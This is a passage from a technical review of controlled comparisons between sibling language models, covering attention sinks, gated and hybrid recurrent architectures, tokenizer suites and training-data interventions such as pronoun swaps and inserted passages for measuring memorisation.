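The studies also give conflicting evidence about superposition. Oskin tested whether neurons respond to seemingly unrelated tokens because of directions they share with many other neurons, as one would expect if features leak into each other. Thirty-two shared directions explained 55% of the baseline neurons' response to these tokens, but 68% of their response to tokens with an obvious common meaning. Oskin takes this as evidence against superposition as the explanation. The test is weak because superposition could involve thousands of directions, and the features that leak into one neuron need not be the ones that dominate across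 the layer.

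## What do models with different attention or layer designs show?

In most language models, many attention heads put much of their weight on the first few tokens of a text, even when those tokens have little to do with what comes next. Researchers call this an attention sink. Sinks are one of the few internal structures that researchers have largely explained by training sibling models for the purpose, though it is less clear how useful sinks are to the model.

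Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, count a head as having an attention sink if it gives the first token more than 30% of its attention, averaged over the positions in a 64-token text. By this measure, 99% of heads have a sink in both the base and chat versions of Llama 3 8B. The share is still 91% when the text consists of random tokens, so the meaning of the first token can't be the cause.

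### Why heads attend to the first token

For each token it can see, a head computes a score, which is high when that token's key vector k matches the current token's query vector q. Softmax turns the scores into weights, and the head outputs a weighted sum of the tokens' value vectors v:

scoreⱼ = q · kⱼ / √d

weights = softmax(scores)

output = Σⱼ weightⱼ vⱼ

Here d is the length of the lists q and k. Softmax weights always add up to 1, so a head must attend to something. An induction head is useful only when the text repeats itself. If it spreads its attention over text that doesn't repeat, it adds a blend of irrelevant information to the residual stream.

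The head can avoid this by attending to a token whose value vector is close to zero. Suppose the first token's value vector has length 0.05 and the others have length 1. A head that gives the first token 95% of its attention adds a vector no longer than 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 1, or about 0.1. The first token suits this role because every later token can attend to it. In Llama 3 8B, Gu and colleagues found that the first token's value vectors were much shorter than those of other tokens, and that its keys lined up well with the other tokens' queries. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) argues that softmax models cannot do certain trigger-dependent tasks without sinks.

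### Siblings without sinks

If this explanation is right, sinks should disappear when the attention weights no longer have to add up to 1. Gu and colleagues tested this with small Llama-style models, which had about 60 million parameters, not counting those for the vocabulary, and were trained on 5 billion tokens. One sibling used a sigmoid in place of softmax, so each weight could be anywhere between 0 and 1 regardless of the others. Another used the sigmoid and then divided the weights by their total.

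| Attention weights | Must add up to 1? | Heads with a sink (%) | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | Yes | 18.2 | 3.73 |
| Sigmoid | No | 0.4 | 3.70 |
| Sigmoid, divided by total | Yes | 30.2 | 3.74 |

The last row shows that the sigmoid alone doesn't remove sinks. At 1 billion parameters, 45.1% of heads had a sink with softmax and 2.5% with the free sigmoid. The researchers report only one figure per design, but differences this large at two sizes are unlikely to be due to chance.

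They also tried keeping softmax and giving each head an extra slot to attend to, with a learned key and a value vector fixed at zero. The sinks moved to the slot: 73% of heads had a sink there, and none had one on the first token. When they fixed the slot's value vector at something other than zero, some sinks moved back. With the longest such vector in one series, 1.5% of heads had a sink on the slot and 25.9% had one on the first token. We would expect this if heads use sinks to avoid adding anything.

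Training settings affect sinks too. Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 0.5, which pulls weights more strongly towards zero during training, increased the share of heads with a sink from 18% to 41%. Lower learning rates weakened sinks. Anyone comparing sinks in two public models should therefore check these settings before attributing a difference to the architecture.

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, removed sinks by giving heads another way to add nothing. They multiplied each head's output by a gate, which the model computes from the current token's vector h:

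gated output = output × sigmoid(W h)

When the gate is near 0, the head adds almost nothing wherever it attends. The researchers compared several gates in mixture-of-experts models with 15 billion parameters, trained on 400 billion tokens. They measured sinks as the average share of attention on the first token, so the percentages below aren't comparable with those of Gu and colleagues.

| Gate | Attention on first token (%) | Perplexity |
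|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7 | 6.026 |
| Between 0 and 1 | 4.8 | 5.761 |
| Between 0.5 and 1 | 45.1 | 5.900 |
| Between 0 and 1, but the same for every input | 36.4 | 5.917 |

A gate that can't go below 0.5 can at most halve a head's output, and with that gate the attention sinks stayed. It still gave almost half of the improvement in perplexity, so gates must also help in ways unrelated to sinks. Qiu and colleagues point to the extra non-linearity, and found that gates make training more stable. Extra parameters don't explain the improvement, since ungated models with more heads or experts improved much less.

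### Sinks and long texts in OlmPool

OlmPool, Ai2's suite of 26 siblings, contains evidence that sinks are useful. Bertsch and colleagues trained every model on the same text, finishing with long documents, and varied four main design choices:

- Query-key normalisation rescales queries and keys to a standard size before the model computes scores. It makes training more stable.
- Grouped-query attention makes several heads share keys and values, which saves memory.
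- Sliding windows limit three of every four layers to the most recent 4,096 tokens, as in *Olmo 3*.
- The context length in pretraining is either 4,096 or 8,192 tokens.

On HELMET, a set of long-text tasks such as retrieval and question answering, the models scored between 29.9 and 56.4 with inputs of about 32,000 tokens. Performance on short texts was a poor predictor of these scores. Pretraining loss, a measure of prediction error, accounted for only 29% of the variation in them, so siblings with similar loss can still differ greatly on long texts.

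Ai2 reports that changing the normalisation in the Olmo 3 design raised the HELMET score by 6 points. But that comparison made two changes at once, removing query-key normalisation and moving the layer's ordinary normalisation from after each attention module and feed-forward block to before it. The suite's full results include models that separate the effects of the two.

| Query-key normalisation | Ordinary normalisation | Olmo 3 design | Llama 3 design |
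|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | After | 47.5 | 48.5 |
| Yes | Before | 46.3 | 51.4 |
| No | Before | 53.7 | 52.4 |

The missing combination can't be tested because training diverged. Bertsch and colleagues attribute most of the difference to query-key normalisation. That fits the Olmo 3 design, where removing it gained 7.4 points and moving the other step lost 1.2. But in the Llama 3 design, moving the other step gained 2.9 points, while removing query-key normalisation gained 1.0.

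Some of these differences may be due to chance. In the four pairs that differ only in their starting weights, the HELMET scores are 1.2, 3.6, 3.9 and 4.5 points apart. This implies a standard deviation of about 2.5 points between runs, so the difference between two single runs has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The gain of 7.4 is about two standard errors, and every other step in the table is less than one. The models in each column share most of their starting weights, so the comparison might be somewhat more precise than this.

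The design choices also interact. Sliding windows lower the score by about 1 point in a model without grouped-query attention and by about 9 points on average in models with it. A single pair of siblings can therefore show the effect of sliding windows in only one design.

Bertsch and colleagues measured sinks as the share of attention on the first 100 visible tokens in long documents. Models without query-key normalisation had stronger sinks, and across the suite, models with stronger sinks tended to have higher HELMET scores (R² of 0.38). This correlation doesn't show that sinks improve the scores, because query-key normalisation might weaken sinks and also harm long-text performance in some other way. For example, models with the normalisation put less attention on a fact that the researchers had planted in a long document, although this measure correlated at most slightly with the scores.

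### Do sinks help?

The results for the gated models suggest the opposite. Qiu and colleagues took a gated and an ungated model, each trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, and trained both further on texts of 32,000 tokens. At that length, the two scored almost the same on RULER, a test of finding and combining information in long texts (79.8 gated, 79.5 ungated). The researchers then extended both models to 128,000 tokens with YaRN, a method that adjusts how a model represents position. At the new length, the gated model scored 58.8 and the ungated one 31.7. Scores at 32,000 tokens also fell after the extension, to 72.9 for the gated model and 37.9 for the ungated one.

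Qiu and colleagues suggest that ungated models rely on sinks and that YaRN disrupts these sinks, but they acknowledge having no rigorous explanation. The gate's other benefits might also have made the model more robust.

These results needn't conflict with OlmPool's, because both may depend on whether a head can add nothing when it has nothing useful to add. Ordinary models do this with sinks, while gated models can use the gate instead. Query-key normalisation makes sinks harder to form without providing another way to do this. Bertsch and colleagues similarly describe sinks as the default strategy in models without a gate or similar mechanism.

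This would also explain why the disadvantage appears on long texts. If all the other tokens have equal scores, the first token's score must exceed theirs by the natural logarithm of their number for it to get half of the attention. That is 8.3 for 4,000 tokens and 10.4 for 32,000. Query-key normalisation limits the size of scores, so a strong sink may be harder to maintain as the text grows.

One way to test whether query-key normalisation does harm through the loss of attention sinks would be to train models with and without the normalisation, and with and without the zero-value slot that Gu and colleagues used, leaving the slot's key unnormalised. The slot is a better choice than a gate because it changes less. If normalisation did much less harm in models with the slot, that would be good evidence that the loss of sinks causes the harm. If it did as much harm with the slot as without it,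 the cause would probably lie elsewhere. Blocking sinks in a finished model wouldn't settle the question, because the model has learned to depend on them.

Testing whether the slot changes how much normalisation hurts performance would take about twice as many runs per arm as a simple comparison of two arms. With a standard deviation of 2.5 points, detecting a change of 6 points would take about six runs in each of the four arms. At OlmPool's size, training those 24 models would take roughly as much computing time as the whole suite did.

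### Recurrent layers in place of attention

Olmo Hybrid involves a larger change. In place of Olmo 3 7B's sliding-window layers, Merrill and colleagues used a type of recurrent layer called Gated DeltaNet. An attention layer keeps the keys and values of every token it can see. Each head of a recurrent layer keeps a single matrix S of fixed size and updates it at every token:

S (new) = α S (I − 2β k kᵀ) + v kᵀ

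output = S (new) q

Here, I is the identity matrix, k has length 1, and the model computes α and β, both between 0 and 1, from the current token. The memory S stores values under keys, and the update changes the value under k from Sk to α(1 − 2β)Sk + v. If β is 0.5, v replaces the old value completely, and if β is close to 1, the old value changes sign. In theory, flipping signs helps a model track things that change repeatedly, such as which variable holds the number 3 after a long series of swaps. Transformers are bad at such tasks but good at recalling exact text, which recurrent models do badly.

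Olmo Hybrid reached Olmo 3 7B's score on MMLU with 49% fewer training tokens. Ai2's *Introducing Olmo Hybrid* (2026) calls this a controlled comparison, but the announcement and the technical report disclose quite a few differences besides the new layers:

- **Shape:** Olmo Hybrid has 30 heads per layer instead of 32, with different dimensions, and 7.0 billion parameters instead of 6.8 billion.
- **Pretraining:** It used the improved data mix from Olmo 3 32B. The report's scaling analysis lists 5.5 trillion tokens for Olmo Hybrid and 5.9 trillion for Olmo 3 7B.
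- **Midtraining:** It followed Olmo 3 32B in its filtered text and merged runs, and doubled the batch size.
- **Long documents:** The released model uses DroPE, which removes the explicit position signals after midtraining, where Olmo 3 uses YaRN.
- **Hardware:** Training moved from Nvidia H100 chips to B200s about halfway through pretraining.
- **Other settings:** The developers made a few more changes to the training configuration, which they describe as minor.

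Merrill and colleagues also trained smaller siblings, from 60 million to 1 billion parameters, on the same data with the same optimizer settings. The hybrid beat the transformer at all seven sizes, which is better evidence that the architecture causes the improvement. The match still isn't exact, since parameter counts differ somewhat between siblings of the same nominal size.

The smaller siblings also help test why the hybrid does better. On an artificial task with 128 swaps or similar updates, the hybrid was almost perfect, but a version that couldn't flip signs got 36% right. On ordinary benchmarks, flipping made no clear difference. At 1 billion parameters, the average error in bits per byte was 0.682 for the transformer, 0.669 for the full hybrid and 0.667 for the hybrid without flipping. Removing the recurrent layers' output gate, which resembles the one that Qiu and colleagues added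 to attention, gave 0.666. Neither feature seems to explain the hybrid's advantage on ordinary text. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that the flipping result may conflict with their theory.

Olmo Hybrid's lead on long texts also has several possible causes. On RULER at 64,000 tokens, Olmo Hybrid scored 85.0 with DroPE, and Olmo 3 scored 70.9 with YaRN. Olmo Hybrid scored 76.9 with YaRN, so more than half of its 14-point lead came from DroPE. Some of the rest might come from removing the sliding windows, regardless of what replaced them. At 32,000 tokens, Olmo Hybrid with YaRN led by 5.8 points. In OlmPool, replacing the sliding windows in the Olmo 3 design with full attention raised the RULER score at that length by 5.2 points. The OlmPool models had much less training, so the similarity may be a coincidence. A sibling of Olmo Hybrid with full attention in every layer would show how much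 the recurrent layers contribute.

### Which tokens the hybrid predicts better

Li and Merrill (2026), in *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level*, looked for the kinds of text on which Olmo Hybrid does better. They ran it and Olmo 3 7B on the same books, articles, code and web pages, and computed a gap for every token:

gap = log P(hybrid) − log P(transformer)

P is the probability a model gave to the token that actually came next. The average gap was 0.0384 for content words, such as nouns and verbs, which means the hybrid gave the right token about 3.9% more probability. For function words, the gap was 0.0238, or about 2.4% more probability. The hybrid's lead was larger on opening brackets than on closing ones, and it almost vanished on tokens that completed a long repeated sequence.

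In artificial tests where the answer depended on something 32 to 1,024 tokens earlier, the hybrid did better at choosing the pronoun for a person with a given role and at identifying which of two entities had a given attribute. The transformer did better at predicting a closing bracket or tag, so distance alone can't explain the hybrid's advantage.

Ai2's *Which tokens does a hybrid model predict better?* (2026) attributes differences between the two models' predictions mostly to architecture. The results from the smaller siblings make that plausible for the average gap, but it is less certain for the pattern across types of token. The study used the final released models, so differences in data, midtraining and position signals could also have contributed. Any improvement to a model might help most with nouns and verbs, where much is left to learn, and least with repeated text, which is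 already easy to predict. Li and Merrill controlled for difficulty and word frequency, and the main pattern remained. But it would be useful to run the same analysis on two checkpoints of Olmo 3 whose average errors differ by as much as the two models' do. If the gap were again largest on content words, the pattern wouldn't be specific to recurrent layers.

The evidence about copying is stronger because it includes a third sibling. Li and Merrill compared a transformer, a hybrid and a purely recurrent model, each with about 1 billion parameters and trained with the same data mix and budget. On tokens that completed a repeated five-token sequence, the recurrent model's error was 0.10 to 0.20 higher than that of either model with attention. Over all tokens, it did about as well as the transformer.

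### From predictions to internals

These results are all about the models' predictions. Li and Merrill suggest that the recurrent layers track the people, objects and events in a document, while attention handles copying and bracket matching. They call this explanation speculative and note that good predictions on repeated text aren't direct evidence of a copying mechanism.

To test the idea, a team could give Olmo Hybrid two prompts that differ only in which of two people is the doctor, followed by the same filler text. A probe could show whether the recurrent memory contains the answer. The team could then copy the memory matrices from one prompt into the other just before the question. If the model's answer changed to the other person, the model would be using information from the memory. If it didn't, the attention layers might be retrieving the answer from the original text, and the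 team could check by blocking their access to the sentence that identifies the doctor.

Even a clear result would only show how Olmo Hybrid solves the task. To learn whether that method causes its lead over Olmo 3, the team could reset the recurrent memory at the start of each sentence, leave attention alone, and check whether the lead shrinks more on content words than on function words. Resetting the memory would also disrupt a model trained without resets, so the team would need sibling models trained with them from the beginning.

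## What do models with different tokenizers show?

The siblings in OlmPool all split text into the same tokens, so researchers can compare their activations position by position. Siblings with different tokenizers can't be compared this way, because one model may receive "unhappiness" as a single token and the other as three. Changing the tokenizer also changes several other things about a model, and studies differ in which of these they hold constant.

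### How a tokenizer gets its vocabulary

Most language models use byte-pair encoding (BPE). The algorithm starts with single characters or bytes, finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens in a sample of text, and adds the merged pair to the vocabulary. It repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a size the developer chose in advance.

Suppose the sample contains "cat" 10 times, "cats" 5 times and "hat" 4 times. The letters "a" and "t" occur together 19 times, so "at" is the first new token. The next tokens are "cat" (15 times), "cats" (5) and "hat" (4). The tokenizer splits "cats" into "cat" and "s" if the developer stops after two merges, but treats it as a single token if the developer stops after three.

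Among other methods, WordPiece divides a pair's count by the counts of its two parts, which favours pairs whose parts rarely occur separately. Unigram starts with a very large vocabulary and removes the least useful tokens. Google's ByT5 gives every byte its own token instead of learning a vocabulary. Developers also set rules for splitting text before the merging starts. The Llama 3.2 tokenizer cuts long numbers into groups of three digits, while the Qwen3 tokenizer separates every digit.

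### What changes along with the tokenizer

A model stores a vector for each token in its vocabulary in an embedding table, and many models have a second table of the same size for predicting the next token. If each vector has 2,048 numbers, a table needs about 524 million weights for a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, but about half a million for a vocabulary of 259 tokens, like ByT5's.

The tokenizer also determines how many tokens a text contains, and therefore how many predictions the model makes on it. A 4,096-token context holds nearly five times as much text with Gemma 2's tokenizer as with ByT5's.

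Prediction error per token also isn't comparable between these siblings. Suppose a byte-level model gives each of the five letters in "hello" a probability of ½, and its sibling gives the single token "hello" a probability of 1/32. Both models give the word the same probability, but the error per token is 1 bit in the byte-level model and 5 bits in its sibling. To match such siblings on prediction error, researchers should divide the total error by the number of bytes, which gives 1 bit per byte for both.

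### Fourteen models with equal numbers of tokens

Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026), in *TokSuite*, trained 14 models with tokenizers from existing systems, including GPT-2, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2. Apart from their embedding tables, the models have the same architecture, with about 1 billion parameters. Each trained for 100,000 steps on about 100 billion tokens of English, Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi.

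The researchers also gave the models the same starting weights as far as possible. A shared seed can't guarantee this when the embedding tables differ in size, so the team combined all 14 vocabularies into a "super vocabulary" and created one starting vector for each token. Each model then took the vectors for its own tokens, so "dog" started with the same vector in every model that had a token for it. The rest of the starting weights were identical.

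The models trained on equal numbers of tokens, so the amount of text differed by tokenizer. The ByT5 model trained on 100 GB, the Gemma 2 model on 471 GB and the XGLM model on 477 GB. The documents came in the same order for every model, so the ByT5 model trained on roughly the first fifth of the XGLM model's text.

The main test was robustness to small changes in spelling and formatting. The team wrote easy multiple-choice questions, such as one about the capital of France, and native speakers made nearly 5,000 test items, mostly altered versions with typing errors, missing accents or unusual characters. The score is the share of its accuracy that a model loses:

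Drop = (accuracy on ordinary questions − accuracy on altered questions) / accuracy on ordinary questions

Here are seven of the 14 models:

| Tokenizer | Vocabulary | Text read (GB) | Accuracy on ordinary questions (%) | Average drop (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokenMonster | 32,000 | 216 | 76 | 17 |
| ByT5 | 259 | 100 | 80 | 22 |
| Comma | 64,000 | 279 | 84 | 22 |
| XGLM | 256,008 | 477 | 86 | 22 |
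| Llama 3.2 | 128,256 | 452 | 87 | 26 |
| Gemma 2 | 256,128 | 471 | 86 | 26 |
| Tekken | 130,000 | 437 | 85 | 27 |

Altıntaş and colleagues highlight TokenMonster, which has the smallest drop even though its developer built its vocabulary from English text alone. They suggest that it helps to represent a word the same way wherever it appears. Many tokenizers have separate tokens for "hello" with and without a space in front, but TokenMonster doesn't.

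But TokenMonster also has the lowest accuracy on ordinary questions, so its accuracy has less room to fall. A model that falls from 95% to guessing at 25% loses 74% of its accuracy, while one that falls from 76% to guessing loses 67%. Multiplying out the averages in the table gives TokenMonster an accuracy of roughly 63% on altered questions, and all seven models fall between 62% and 67%. TokenMonster therefore seems to do worse than the others on ordinary questions and about as well on altered ones.

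The result for XGLM is more convincing. When the researchers wrote questions in styled characters, such as circled or double-struck letters, the average drop was 9% for XGLM and at least 58% for every other model. XGLM's tokenizer converts these characters to ordinary letters before splitting the text, which removes the styling before the text reaches the model. On a different set of changes, such as upside-down text, most of which the conversion can't undo, XGLM had the largest drop of all 14 models. Together, these results are good evidence that the conversion causes XGLM's advantage on styled characters. The drawback is that a model with this tokenizer can't write styled characters.

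### Does equal text change the result?

To check whether the amount of text mattered, Altıntaş and colleagues retrained four of the models on the same text as the Llama 3.2 model. Comma's tokenizer splits that text into more pieces, so the Comma model needed about 162,000 steps.

| Tokenizer | Equal tokens: text read (GB) | Equal tokens: drop (%) | Equal text: tokens (billions) | Equal text: drop (%) |
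|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 452 | 26 | 105 | 23 |
| Gemma 2 | 471 | 26 | 100 | 24 |
| Qwen3 | 411 | 26 | 115 | 25 |
| Comma | 279 | 22 | 170 | 24 |

Altıntaş and colleagues conclude that robustness depends on the tokenizer, not on the amount of text. The changes are small, but Comma's 4-point lead disappears when the models read the same text, so the control gives no reason to think that these four tokenizers differ in robustness.

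The Llama row helps show how much of this is chance. Llama was trained twice with the same tokenizer, text and number of steps, and only a slight change in batch order, but its drop differed by 3 points. Three Llama runs with different starting weights had drops of 24%, 26% and 27%. The study's significance tests resample the questions but not the training runs, so they don't account for this variation.

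The control also leaves out ByT5 and TokenMonster, the two models trained on the least text. The ByT5 model would have needed about 450,000 steps to train on as much text as the Llama model did.

### The same documents in the same order

Meister (2026), in *Tokenizer ablations*, released 220 models trained with 94 tokenizers. They range from 0.22 to 1.27 billion parameters and fall into five groups that differ in model size, training data or both. Within a group, the models share their optimizer settings and read identical documents in an identical order. The number of tokens and the amount of text per context window therefore differ, which Meister calls "the effect under study, not a confound to remove." (The release page also gives a single token budget for each group, so a team that needs exactly equal text should check where each run stopped.)

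Training the models on equal numbers of tokens suits a developer who has a fixed number of training steps and wants the tokenizer that makes the best use of them. If a tokenizer fits more text into those steps, the comparison should count that as an advantage. Training the models on equal amounts of the same text suits a researcher who wants to know whether splitting that text differently changes what a model learns from it.

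Whether sibling models are given equal numbers of weight updates or equal amounts of text can change what a comparison of their internals finds. Suppose a team finds more neurons for Turkish in TokSuite's Gemma 2 model than in its ByT5 model. The Gemma 2 model was also trained on much more Turkish text, which could explain the difference by itself. Training both on the same text would rule out that explanation, but the ByT5 model would then have several times as many weight updates. No design can equalise both, so a finding that holds under both designs is much stronger evidence than one that holds under only one.

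Meister's collection also has pairs that differ in one feature of the tokenizer. For example, two of its tokenizers share their splitting rules, sample text and vocabulary size, but one uses BPE and the other Unigram. Five tokenizers differ only in vocabulary size, which ranges from 64,004 to 200,004 tokens.

Meister withheld models that had defective tokenizers. One family of tokenizers deleted line breaks, and another tokenizer separated accents and vowel signs from their letters in scripts such as Bengali, Thai and Arabic. Either fault would be a serious hidden difference between models. For example, a model that never saw a line break would probably be worse at writing Python, and a researcher might wrongly attribute this to the BPE algorithm or the vocabulary size. Where Meister retrained a model with a corrected tokenizer, the collection includes the new version.

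### Why fourteen models can't isolate one feature

TokSuite's tokenizers differ simultaneously in algorithm, vocabulary size, sample text, splitting rules and treatment of unusual characters. Researchers can therefore learn that the Gemma 2 tokenizer produces a different model from GPT-2's, but usually not which feature of the tokenizer is responsible. XGLM's advantage on styled text is an exception because researchers know exactly what its tokenizer does to styled characters.

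Lopardo, Salim and colleagues (2026) show in *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* that such a small and varied set can be misleading. They compared 29 measures of tokenizer quality, such as the number of tokens per word, with benchmark scores for 159 models from three suites. The strongest correlation across all the models was 0.27, which accounts for about 7% of the variation in scores.

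Correlations within a single suite were much stronger. One new measure scores how closely tokens resemble natural units of language. Among the TokSuite models, its correlation with average performance in English was −0.85, so models with less natural tokens tended to do better, the opposite of what Lopardo and colleagues had predicted. In their own suite of more carefully controlled models, the measure had no consistent relationship with performance. Someone who studied only TokSuite might have concluded that less natural tokens reliably improve performance.

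The effect of vocabulary size is hard to isolate even when developers change nothing else, because a larger vocabulary also adds parameters. Lopardo and colleagues point out that the TokSuite models range from 1.3 to 2.3 billion parameters because their vocabularies differ in size. In their own 350-million-parameter English models, those with larger vocabularies performed better (a correlation of 0.93), but the embedding table also grew from 17 million to 201 million parameters. The improvement could come from the longer tokens or from the extra parameters.

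### One token or three digits

All these results concern performance. The best controlled evidence about internals comes from very small models that do addition. In *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) argue that the tokenizer matters mainly because it sets what a model has to predict in one step. If 578 is a single token, the model must work out all three digits before it produces anything, whereas it can work them out one at a time if each digit is a token.

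A new tokenizer changes both a model's input and its output, so an ordinary pair of siblings can't test this idea. Baeumel and colleagues separated the two changes by training models on sums such as 347 + 231 = 578. The numbers being added were either whole tokens or split into digits, and the answer was independently one or the other, which gave four arms. All the models have the same vocabulary of 1,003 tokens, including one for every number from 0 to 999, so their embedding tables are the same size. Each model has four layers and about 3.4 million parameters.

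The researchers trained 720 models, using 10 seeds for each combination of arm, learning rate and weight decay. They wrote numbers with the units digit first so that a model could produce each digit without knowing the later ones. Then, for the five most accurate checkpoints in each arm, they trained probes to predict the digits of the answer from the activations at the equals sign, just before the model starts to answer.

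| Numbers being added | Answer | Correct answers (%) | Digits a linear probe could read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split | Split | 100 | Units only |
| Whole | Split | 98.6 | Units only |
| Split | Whole | 98.9 | All three |
| Whole | Whole | 85.3 | All three, but units weakly |

When the answer was one token, the probes could read all three digits by the last layer. When it was split into several tokens, they could read the units digit, which the model produces first, but did little better than guessing on the other two. The format of the numbers being added made almost no difference.

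The exception is the last row, where a linear probe did poorly on the units digit. Baeumel and colleagues suggest two reasons: these models often got the units digit wrong, and they may store it in a form that a linear probe can't read, since a probe with a hidden layer did much better.

The result for split answers is more informative. A model that gives a three-digit answer in one token must have computed all the digits by then, so it would be surprising if the probes didn't find them. A model with split answers could also compute the later digits early, but apparently doesn't. Baeumel and colleagues say that training gives it no reward for doing so. This is slightly too strong, because later positions can attend to the equals sign and could use a digit stored there, but they can also compute the digit themselves, so storing it early would help little. The probes can't rule out that the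 later digits are present in a form that is harder to read.

When the researchers wrote numbers in the normal order, the later digits became partly readable in the models with split answers. In this order, a model has to look ahead. The 6 in 347 + 285 = 632, for example, depends on the 1 carried from the tens column. For the second digit, the probe's accuracy at the last layer rose from 11% to 29% in models that read split numbers, and from 12% to 69% in models that read whole ones. The need to look ahead explains why both figures rose but not why they ended 40 points apart, which suggests that the way a model reads numbers also affects what it computes.

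Baeumel and colleagues conclude from the training curves that performance depends on the answer's format. But among the best checkpoints with one-token answers, splitting the numbers being added into multiple tokens raised accuracy from 85.3% to 98.9%.

These findings may or may not carry over to large language models, but they are a reason to compare such models carefully. Llama 3, Pythia and OLMo 2 have tokens for numbers with several digits, while Qwen2, Mistral and Gemma 2 split numbers into single digits. If a team finds different circuits for addition in Pythia and Gemma 2, the tokenizers could be the cause. Baeumel and colleagues examined 120 recent papers on mathematical reasoning and found that 83 compared models of both kinds without mentioning the difference.

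### Comparing strings inside one model

Researchers can also estimate one effect of a tokenizer without training sibling models. In *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025) estimated how much more probability a model gives to a string, such as "hello", when the string has its own token. Comparing strings inside the vocabulary with strings outside it would mix the effect of having a token with the effect of being common, because BPE gives tokens to common strings.

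Their solution is regression discontinuity, a method from economics and psychology. BPE adds tokens in a definite order, and the developer stops at some round number, such as 32,000. The string that would have been number 32,001 is hardly different from number 31,999, but only one of them gets a token. The researchers ran BPE past the cut-off to find the strings that just missed, then fitted this equation to strings in a window of 5,000 around it:

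Average log-probability = f(rank) + effect × (1 if inside the vocabulary, 0 if outside)

Here f is a smooth function, in this case a straight line, that describes how the probability changes with a string's position in the order. The effect is the size of the jump at the cut-off. In the small example above, a cut-off after three merges would make "cats" the last string inside and "hat" the first one outside.

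The method assumes that there would be no jump without the cut-off. This is plausible because developers choose the vocabulary size without looking at the individual strings near the cut-off. However, strings in one model can affect each other, as sibling models can when one is trained on another's text. For example, if "cats" has no token, the model gets more training on "cat" and "s". This effect is probably small near the cut-off, where each string is fairly rare.

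In a model with 57 million parameters, strings just inside the vocabulary had an average log-probability of −7.72, compared with −10.60 for those just outside. The difference of 2.88 means that having a token makes a string about 18 times as probable. The estimate was unstable with windows narrower than 500 strings but became stable from about 1,000. In a model with 850 million parameters, the difference was about 1, which means a token makes a string about 2.7 times as probable.

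Some such effect is inevitable at the start of training, because an untrained model with 32,000 tokens gives each one a probability of about 1/32,000, and a string that needs two tokens gets the square of that. The jump shrank rapidly in the first 2,000 steps, as expected, but in the small model it then slowly grew again. A perfect model would show no jump, so training does not simply remove the tokenizer's influence.

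The estimate applies to strings near the cut-off and may not hold for very common words. It also describes the model's output, not its internals, but a team could study the internals with the same method. For example, it could train a probe to detect whether a word is a noun from the activations at the word's last token, and record the first layer at which the probe succeeds. If the probe succeeded a layer or two later for words just outside the vocabulary, that would be evidence that the model uses its early layers to put split words back together. Each word counts as a separate trial, like each passage inserted in Hubble, so one model is enough for a usable estimate, though only for that model.

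## What do models trained on different data show?

Training data is an easy design choice to change, since the architecture and the training code can stay as they are. Changing only one thing about the data is much harder. Suppose a team wants to know how legal documents affect a model that normally trains on 100 billion tokens. Every way of finding out has a side effect:

| Treatment | Example | What else changes |
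|---|---|---|
| Add text | 5 billion tokens of legal documents on top of the usual 100 billion | The model trains for longer |
| Replace text | Legal documents in place of 5 billion of the usual tokens | The model gets less of everything else |
| Remove text | The usual mix without its legal documents | Training is shorter, or the model gets more of everything else |
| Repeat text | The same legal documents four times | The model gets less distinct text for its budget |
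| Reorder text | All the legal documents at the end | The model learns them at a lower learning rate and has less time to forget them |

Adding a new kind of data can also make training longer, and an extra sibling can help separate the two effects. For example, a team that adds 5 billion tokens of legal text can also train a model on 5 billion extra tokens of ordinary text. If the effect comes from the legal text rather than the longer training, the two models should differ.

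### Swapping pronouns late in training

In 2023, Biderman and colleagues changed masculine pronouns to feminine ones in the data for the last part of Pythia's training. The side effects were small because they replaced only single words. They repeated the last 21 billion tokens of training, or 7%, in the same order for four models trained on deduplicated data, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, they also repeated the last 21%.

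WinoBias tests whether a model prefers the stereotypical pronoun for someone in a given occupation. The retrained models chose that pronoun less often than the originals at every size, and the largest switched from favouring it to favouring the other pronoun. The retrained models also showed less bias on a second benchmark, CrowS-Pairs, though its scores were noisy.

Biderman and colleagues argue that the design isolates the effect of how often each pronoun appears. It comes close, but changing pronouns without changing names turns "John lost his keys" into "John lost her keys", which also weakens the link between names and pronouns.

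The experiment measured only behaviour, and at least two internal changes could explain the result. Training might have weakened the models' associations between occupations and genders, or it might have made "she" more likely in every context. The second change would lower the bias score for mechanics without changing how the model represents mechanics. Researchers could test which change occurred by training probes to predict gender from the activations at the word "mechanic" in both siblings, before any pronoun appears.

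### Inserting passages at random

In natural text, the passages that recur most are often easy to learn anyway, which makes the effect of repetition hard to isolate. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, avoided this problem by randomly assigning each book passage, biography or test question to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times in the training text. Some of the smaller sets used only powers of 16.

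With enough passages, the groups should be about equally easy to learn on average, so a difference between them is an effect of repetition. The passages with zero copies are a control within the same model, and the standard sibling is a second control. To make sure the zero-copy passages did not appear in the training data, the researchers removed 7,540 documents that matched any of the inserted texts.

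The researchers placed each insertion between two documents and trimmed the sequence back to its normal length. The inserted copies totaled 79.9 million tokens, or 0.08% of the smaller training corpus, so they displaced very little of the other training text.

One test checks whether a model's prediction error can reveal which texts it trained on. It compares a passage inserted into the training data with one that the researchers held back, both from little-known books. The guess is that the passage with the lower error was in the training data. For the model with 8 billion parameters and 500 billion training tokens, this guess is right 54% of the time if the inserted passage appeared once, 73% if it appeared 16 times, and 99.6% if it appeared 64 times.

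The lottery supports claims about individual passages, but comparisons between whole models are harder to interpret. The 8-billion-parameter model memorised less when trained on 500 billion tokens than on 100 billion, with the same number of copies. Wei and colleagues conclude that a larger corpus dilutes the passages. But the copies were also about five times further apart, which gave the model more time to forget each one.

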